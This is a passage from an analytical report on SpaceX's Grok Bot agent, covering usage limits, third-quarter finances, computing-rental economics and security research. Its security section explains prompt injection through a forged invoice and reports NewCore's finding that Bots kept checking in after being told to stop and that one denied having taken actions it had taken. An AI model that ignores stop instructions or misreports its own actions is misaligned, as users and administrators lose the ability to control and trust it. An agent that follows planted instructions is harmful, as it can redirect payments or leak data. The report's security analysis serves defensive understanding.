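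A deliberate cut seems the most likely explanation. Musk gave the cost as the reason someone had run out early, and he wrote that it "was" too high, as if the company had already acted. A cut would also fit the numbers, because if SpaceX halved an allowance midweek, a subscriber who had used 50% or 56% of the old one would immediately reach the new limit. But IBTimes UK reports that some allowances went up and down overnight, which a single cut wouldn't explain, so there may also have been a metering fault.

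Musk didn't say which plans he meant or how much smaller the allowances had become. "Revenue" is also ambiguous, because Grok Bot has no price of its own. In the earlier example, Grok Bot breaks even at 28 tasks a week if SpaceX credits it with the whole $30 of a Premium plan, but at nine if SpaceX credits it with a third and gives the rest to the chatbot, Cursor and X. SpaceX hasn't published its rule for dividing the revenue.

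When another user complained, Musk asked whether upgrading to a bigger plan would be too expensive. An upgrade would help SpaceX if the subscriber needed only slightly more than Premium offers. In the example, a subscriber with 40 tasks a week costs SpaceX $10, leaving a loss of about $3 on Premium but a surplus of $13 on Super. An upgrade to Ultra wouldn't help if the subscriber then used the whole allowance.

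Zhidongxi found no announced plan from SpaceX for the allowances by 3 November, and no later announcement has surfaced. Version 1.0, which the company called more efficient, came out the day after Musk's reply. After the complaints, SpaceXSI's *Pricing* still listed the October prices and multiples, but unchanged multiples don't rule out a cut in the allowances. Premium would still offer "4x" the usage of Plus if the company had cut both in half.

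### What the third-quarter results cover

SpaceX reported its results for July to September on 20 October. Its AI division, which the accounts call Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the previous quarter's revenue at $2.56 billion. The division made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

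It also spent $16.4 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment, more than twice its revenue. Accountants spread such capital spending over the years the equipment is in use, so most of it hasn't yet reduced the operating profit. If SpaceX spread the $16.4 billion evenly over five years, it would add $820 million to costs every quarter, nearly double the profit the division has just reported, so the equipment will have to bring in a lot of new revenue. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expects spending across the whole company to rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth.

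Very little of the AI segment's $7.56 billion in revenue can have come from Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) breaks the total into $538 million of advertising and $7.022 billion of "solutions and infrastructure", which combines subscriptions with the rent that other companies pay for SpaceX's computers. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok, but that doesn't show how much each contributed.

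Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* reports that Anthropic's contract is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre called Colossus 1. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it paid $3.75 billion, which is half of the division's revenue and 56% of its growth over the year.

Google also rents capacity, so renting probably accounted for well over half of the growth. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that renting had already driven the division's growth in the second quarter. Cursor joined on 14 August, so it counted towards only about half of the third quarter.

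The division's profit is therefore weak evidence that its own products make money, because rental profit from Anthropic could easily offset a loss on Grok Bot. If SpaceX kept 40% of Anthropic's payments as operating profit, that would be $1.5 billion, and the rest of the division would have lost about $1.1 billion. The 40% is only a guess, and those losses would include the cost of training models and running the Grok chatbot.

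### How much Grok Bot could bring in

The 800,000 paid weekly users of early October would bring in roughly $72 million a quarter if each paid $30 a month, and $480 million if each paid $200. Those totals equal 1% and 6% of the AI division's third-quarter revenue.

This calculation assumes that each of the 800,000 pays full price for a separate plan for three months, and it attributes all of the money to Grok Bot. Most of these assumptions make the totals too high. Premium costs only $25 a month with annual billing, and Leviim saw half-price offers for the first month. Many subscribers would also have paid for their plan without Grok Bot. But the totals leave out top-ups.

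The upper figure is unrealistic because it is based on everyone paying for the most expensive plan. If 80% paid $30, 15% paid $100 and 5% paid $200, the average would be $49 and the quarterly total about $118 million. Grok Bot's contribution to the third quarter must have been smaller still, because it was on sale for only 51 days of the quarter and had fewer users for most of that time.

The costs could also be large relative to the product's revenue but small relative to the company's spending. If all 800,000 were on the $30 plan and gave their Bots 60 tasks a week, each costing SpaceX $0.25, the company would lose about $84 million a quarter on $72 million of revenue. That loss would equal half of one percent of what the division spent on equipment.

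SpaceX still had a good reason to act early. If the number of users kept growing by 14% a week, the rate SpaceX gave in London, that loss would reach about $680 million a quarter within sixteen weeks, more than the whole division's operating profit.

### Renting the computers out or using them

The cost of running Grok Bot includes the rent SpaceX could have earned by leasing the same chips to other companies. That rent has been rising. Musk told analysts that companies looking for computing power were "hounding" SpaceX, and that customers were renewing contracts at higher prices per watt. Even if Grok Bot needs fewer chips per task next year, SpaceX may give up more rent on each one.

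Renting out computing capacity seems to be very profitable. Musk said it was "not impossible" that new capacity would pay for itself in six months in 2027. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculated a payback of 2.2 months, even at twice the cost SpaceX had disclosed. The disclosed cost probably left something out, because this payback is so much faster than Musk's hopeful forecast.

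Musk said SpaceX aimed to split its computing capacity equally between its own AI products and outside customers. He also said Grok Bot might eventually use most of the division's capacity. At its October size, Grok Bot's revenue alone couldn't come close to justifying that share. Anthropic's $3.75 billion a quarter is about eight times the highest estimate of Grok Bot's quarterly revenue and 52 times the lowest.

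Musk's own forecasts lead to a similar answer. In August, Hong reported that SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity and was aiming for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which Musk thought could bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year. That is at least $30 billion a year per gigawatt. To match that revenue per watt, Grok Bot would have to run on less than 5% of the August capacity, even if every user paid $200 a month. If Musk's forecast is far too optimistic, as it may well be, Grok Bot could use more capacity and still compare well with renting.

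SpaceX has reasons to run Grok Bot even if renting out its computers pays better today. Renting to Anthropic helps a rival AI company serve its customers, and the contract ends in 2029. EconoTimes cites the analyst Craig Moffett, who argues that the AI boom will ultimately need customers outside the technology industry. An agent that files invoices for a small firm could attract such customers. If demand for rented capacity fell, SpaceX would also benefit from having its own use for it.

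### A passing cost, or a price that can't last

The optimistic view is that SpaceX was paying to win customers, as many young companies do, and that costs will fall before the losses become a problem. Meta is also counting on lower costs for its agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run and that the company expected to make its use of computing power ten times more efficient within a year. If SpaceX managed the same, a task that costs 25 cents would cost 2.5 cents, and a $30 plan would cover about 277 tasks a week instead of 28.

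People would use the Bot more if it became more efficient, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would save no money if use also grew tenfold. Having the Bot check an inbox every fifteen minutes takes no extra effort, so people have little reason to cut back until they hit a limit. They would also be willing to hand over more jobs as it became more reliable. Meta's plan, moreover, is a forecast by a company with an interest in calming its investors.

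SpaceX's rivals were also tightening usage limits. Wikitree reported that other AI companies changed how they counted usage in the same week, and TechRadar described ChatGPT users calling OpenAI's new limits the "end of an era". This makes it less likely that Grok Bot's problem came only from poor product design or an unusually generous launch offer. It also gives SpaceX some protection against losing subscribers, since those who leave over a smaller allowance may not find a much better deal elsewhere.

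The $30 price seems more likely to last than the amount of work it covered in October. SpaceX kept the price and apparently gave subscribers less, which is effectively a price rise for anyone who had been using the full allowance. Light users would hardly notice, but heavy users would have to buy top-ups, move to a bigger plan or give their Bots less to do.

The user counts of 418,000 and 800,000, and the outside estimates up to 26 October, all date from before the complaints, so they measure demand for a more generous Grok Bot than subscribers probably got in November. A new count of paid weekly users, including how many bought top-ups, would show whether people still wanted it on the new terms.

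## Security research and a reported leak of private data

In October 2026, a technology executive said that Grok Bot had posted his bank details in his company's Slack, where colleagues could read them. The next month, two Israeli security firms, Profero and NewCore, published problems they had found by testing the product. Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by then.

### Why a signed-in agent raises the stakes

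An agent can act on a mistake before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's mistake gives the user a bad answer that she can ignore. Suppose the owner of the small firm receives a forged invoice with a note that the supplier has changed banks. If a chatbot wrongly told her that the bill looked genuine, she could still phone the supplier to check. A Bot signed in to her bookkeeping site could change the supplier's bank details, and her next payment would go to the fraudster.

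The agent can reach more data and systems in a larger company. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* notes that an agent with business logins may inherit access to customer records, email and internal applications. The agent needs much of that access to do its job, so removing the risk would make it less useful.

The note on the forged invoice is what security researchers call a prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in an email or web page, hoping that the model will treat them as a request from the user. Unlike ordinary software, which can keep commands separate from data, a language model processes both as text and sometimes follows instructions it shouldn't. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data* (2026), which covers an attack of this kind on the Grok chatbot, argues that language models can't solve the root cause. If so, the makers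 of agents can make these attacks rarer and limit the damage, but they can't promise to stop them all.

### Bank details in a company's Slack

An agent can leak private data without an attacker. Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, published by the news site Cybernews on 7 October, that Shane Mac, a technology company's chief executive, had connected Grok Bot to his bank account and that his balances and spending then appeared in the company's Slack. This invaded his privacy, but colleagues can't use a balance to take money as they might use a password or card number.

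Ancell attributes the leak to Mac's Bots sharing one cloud computer. That is plausible, because on a shared computer a Bot that posts updates to Slack could use a bank login opened for another Bot.

But the shared computer explains only how a Bot could get the data, not why it posted it. A loosely worded instruction to share whatever it found may have led it to do so. Auto Review, the model that checks a Bot's actions, must also have allowed the message, unless Mac had approved it or turned Auto Review off.

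The article's subheading says that Mac "should've read the fine print". SpaceXAI had indeed warned users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary, in a version of the manual from before Team Bots existed. But a customer who relied on the loose wording of its enterprise announcement would have expected a bank login to stay with one Bot.

SpaceX has kept the shared computer and still warns about it. The manual that SpaceXSI updated on 23 November advises people to sign out of any service their Bots no longer need. Some approval cards now warn that an action "shares your data outside this chat". Such a card could have stopped Mac's leak if he had seen it in time, but it isn't clear whether the warning existed in October.

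The story doesn't seem to have put many people off. Outside estimates of Grok Bot's daily users were still rising nearly three weeks later.

### Profero's eight weaknesses

*פקודה אחת ל-Grok Bot עלולה לחשוף מידע רגיש של הארגון* (2026), a story on the Israeli news site Walla, reported on 9 November that Profero's researchers had found eight weaknesses in Grok Bot. Hackers might be able to use them to take over a user's work environment remotely and steal sensitive information.

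Two weeks later, Kahan (2026) gave a longer account in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, an article for the news site ynet. Omri Segev Moyal of Profero published the research. According to Kahan, a successful attacker could get into the websites the user's Bots were signed in to, take over connected services such as email and calendars, and keep that access without the user noticing.

Kahan writes that the attacker would gain full control of "the entire server". This could mean the user's own cloud computer, in which case the attacker gets one person's data. It could also mean the larger machine that runs many users' computers, in which case other customers are at risk too and the isolation that Cursor describes has failed. The first meaning is more likely, because all the harms that Kahan lists affect a single user's accounts, and Walla's summary refers only to the work environment.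 One person's accounts can still include a whole company's customer records.

Profero said it had told SpaceX about the weakness on 24 August, 13 days after Grok Bot's release. More than 75 days and 240 software updates later, the weakness was still open and Profero had received no substantive answer. It is unclear whether this applies to all eight weaknesses or only the most serious, and whether SpaceX has fixed any of them since.

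If Profero's dates are right, SpaceX had known about the problem for ten days when it opened Grok Bot to large companies. Its announcement included a section headed "Secure by default". The London and October counts both date from when the weakness was open. SpaceX was releasing more than three updates a day, so the delay wasn't due to a slow release process. But a flaw in how a product isolates its work can take much longer to fix than an ordinary bug, and SpaceX may have been working on it without telling Profero.

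### NewCore's finding about unapproved actions

Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) says Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at NewCore, found that Grok Bot wakes in the background, decides what to do and uses connected apps under the user's identity. It does this without an attacker and without anyone sending it a message first. Hoorvitch considers this behavior part of the product's design, so there is no conventional bug to patch.

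During setup, SpaceX shows users a short message saying that the Bot keeps working while they are away and interacts with connected apps. But the message soon scrolls off the screen, and users don't have to agree to it. The documentation mentioned automatic check-ins but not that they could reach connected apps.

The Bots still asked for permission before changing anything in an app, so the "unapproved actions" in the headlines were mainly attempts to read data. Grok Bot is meant to take most actions without asking, and it would be almost useless if it needed permission to read each email. NewCore's other findings are more troubling. Telling the Bot to stop didn't end the check-ins, the check-ins left no record in the chat, and when users asked about them, a Bot said it had taken no action.

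The Bot's false denials may occur because the background work never enters the chat history, which could leave the model that answers the user with no record of it. That would be a design fault and not deliberate concealment, but the user would still get a wrong answer. It would also weaken the advice to ask a Bot for a log of its actions, since the log could omit the same work.

Some coverage claimed more than the evidence showed. Developpez.com's *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* says in its headline that the Bots accessed data in employees' calendars, email, Slack and GitHub accounts. Its summary says that two Bots linked to NewCore employees' accounts made 31 requests to such services in five days, or about three a day for each Bot. A request can fail or be blocked before it returns any data, and Kahan's article says only that the agents "tried" to reach emails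 and calendars. The headline also says the Bots were installed on employees' computers, but they normally run in the cloud.

NewCore reported the behaviour to Grok Bot's support desk on 4 November, two days after the release of version 1.0, which SpaceXSI advertised as able to take on work without being asked. Eight days after the report, Cursor's dashboard gained a switch for "proactive messages". Team administrators can use it to turn off the check-ins, which are on by default. It isn't clear whether people on individual plans have such a switch, or whether NewCore's report prompted the change. SpaceXSI didn't respond to requests for comment.

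### The protections SpaceX describes

SpaceXSI says that it guards against hostile instructions by marking outside content as untrusted before the model reads it and by using Auto Review to compare a Bot's actions with what the user asked for. Other controls, such as limits on the sites a Bot can reach, don't depend on a model's judgment. According to the manual, the controls together "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk.

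Many of the stronger controls are available only to companies on the Enterprise plan, and an administrator has to set them up.

| Protection | Who can use it | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Review | Everyone | On, but users can switch it off |
| Limits on which sites Bots can reach | Enterprise | All sites allowed |
| Separate record of Bots' actions | Enterprise | Off |
| Screening of what the model reads by the company's own security server | Enterprise, in beta | Not set up |
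| Switch to stop unprompted check-ins | Team administrators | Check-ins allowed |

The separate record would help with the problem NewCore found, because an administrator could compare a Bot's account of its work with what it had done. SpaceXSI says the feature records actions such as commands and keeps the records for 90 days. The owner of a small firm on a $30 plan doesn't get this feature, so she may have only the chat and the Bot's own answers to rely on.

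Limits on sites can reduce the damage from a hostile instruction by restricting where a Bot can send data, but they have gaps. SpaceXSI calls the option for companies to block a list of sites "best effort, not a security boundary". A list of permitted sites doesn't apply to connected apps without a separate setting.

Some of the company's assurances are compatible with Profero's findings. Cursor's servers hold the tokens for connected apps, so an attacker couldn't copy the tokens from the cloud computer, but someone in control of a Bot might still be able to use its connected apps. Cursor also holds two international security certifications that cover Grok Bot. These certify how the company manages security and AI, so the product could still have serious flaws.

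### Findings about other Grok products

Several security stories from 2026 concern products with similar names and aren't evidence of flaws in Grok Bot. In August, for example, Ars Technica covered an attack on the Grok chatbot that could expose users' chats and other personal information. xAI had known about the attack since June, and it still worked when the article appeared. Profero's complaint of a slow response is similar, but both accounts of delay come from people outside the company.

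Grok Build, the coding tool, uploaded too much of its users' data in July, and Axios reported that it was unclear how many people this affected. A separate problem involved apps that people had made with the tool and put online. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reported that anyone could open 35,578 of these apps without signing in. Some exposed internal data from X, SpaceXSI and 30 other organisations.

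Claroc, the firm behind that research, had checked 37,571 working apps, so about 95% were open. It estimated that between 650 and 800 of the open apps, or roughly 2%, contained highly sensitive information. Claroc could calculate these percentages because it knew how many apps it had checked, but nobody outside SpaceX can calculate similar percentages for Grok Bot's users.

### Why there is no rate of harm per user

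A demonstration in a test account can prove that an attack is possible, so Profero's research could be correct even if no criminal had ever used the weaknesses. To estimate how often such attacks happen, researchers would also need to know how many criminals are trying them, how many users have a vulnerable setup and how often attacks on those users succeed.

NewCore's finding probably applies to many other users' Bots, because the check-ins are part of the design and are on by default. But two Bots watched for five days are too few to show how often a typical Bot checks in, and a background check of the owner's calendar may be harmless.

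Mac's case shows that a leak can happen in ordinary use, but not how common leaks are. If his was the only one by early October, the rate was one for every 800,000 paid weekly users. If only one victim in a thousand spoke publicly, there were a thousand leaks, or one for every 800 users. Both rates are guesses. Most people whose bank balance appeared in front of colleagues would have little reason to publicise it, and some victims never find out.

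SpaceX could make a better estimate because Cursor monitors the cloud computers for abuse and the support desk receives customers' complaints. SpaceX could publish the number of confirmed leaks and account takeovers per 100,000 users, preferably with an outside auditor checking the count.

Security firms gain from alarming findings because they sell protection against the risks they describe. Gen Digital, for example, owns the antivirus brand Norton. In Knight's *Grok Bot security* (2026), an article for the technology site SiliconANGLE, the company's Howie Xu argues that assistants such as Grok Bot call for a new kind of antivirus. Firms with this incentive may overstate the scale of a danger, but their technical findings can still be right. SpaceX can test those findings on its own systems and publish evidence if they are wrong.
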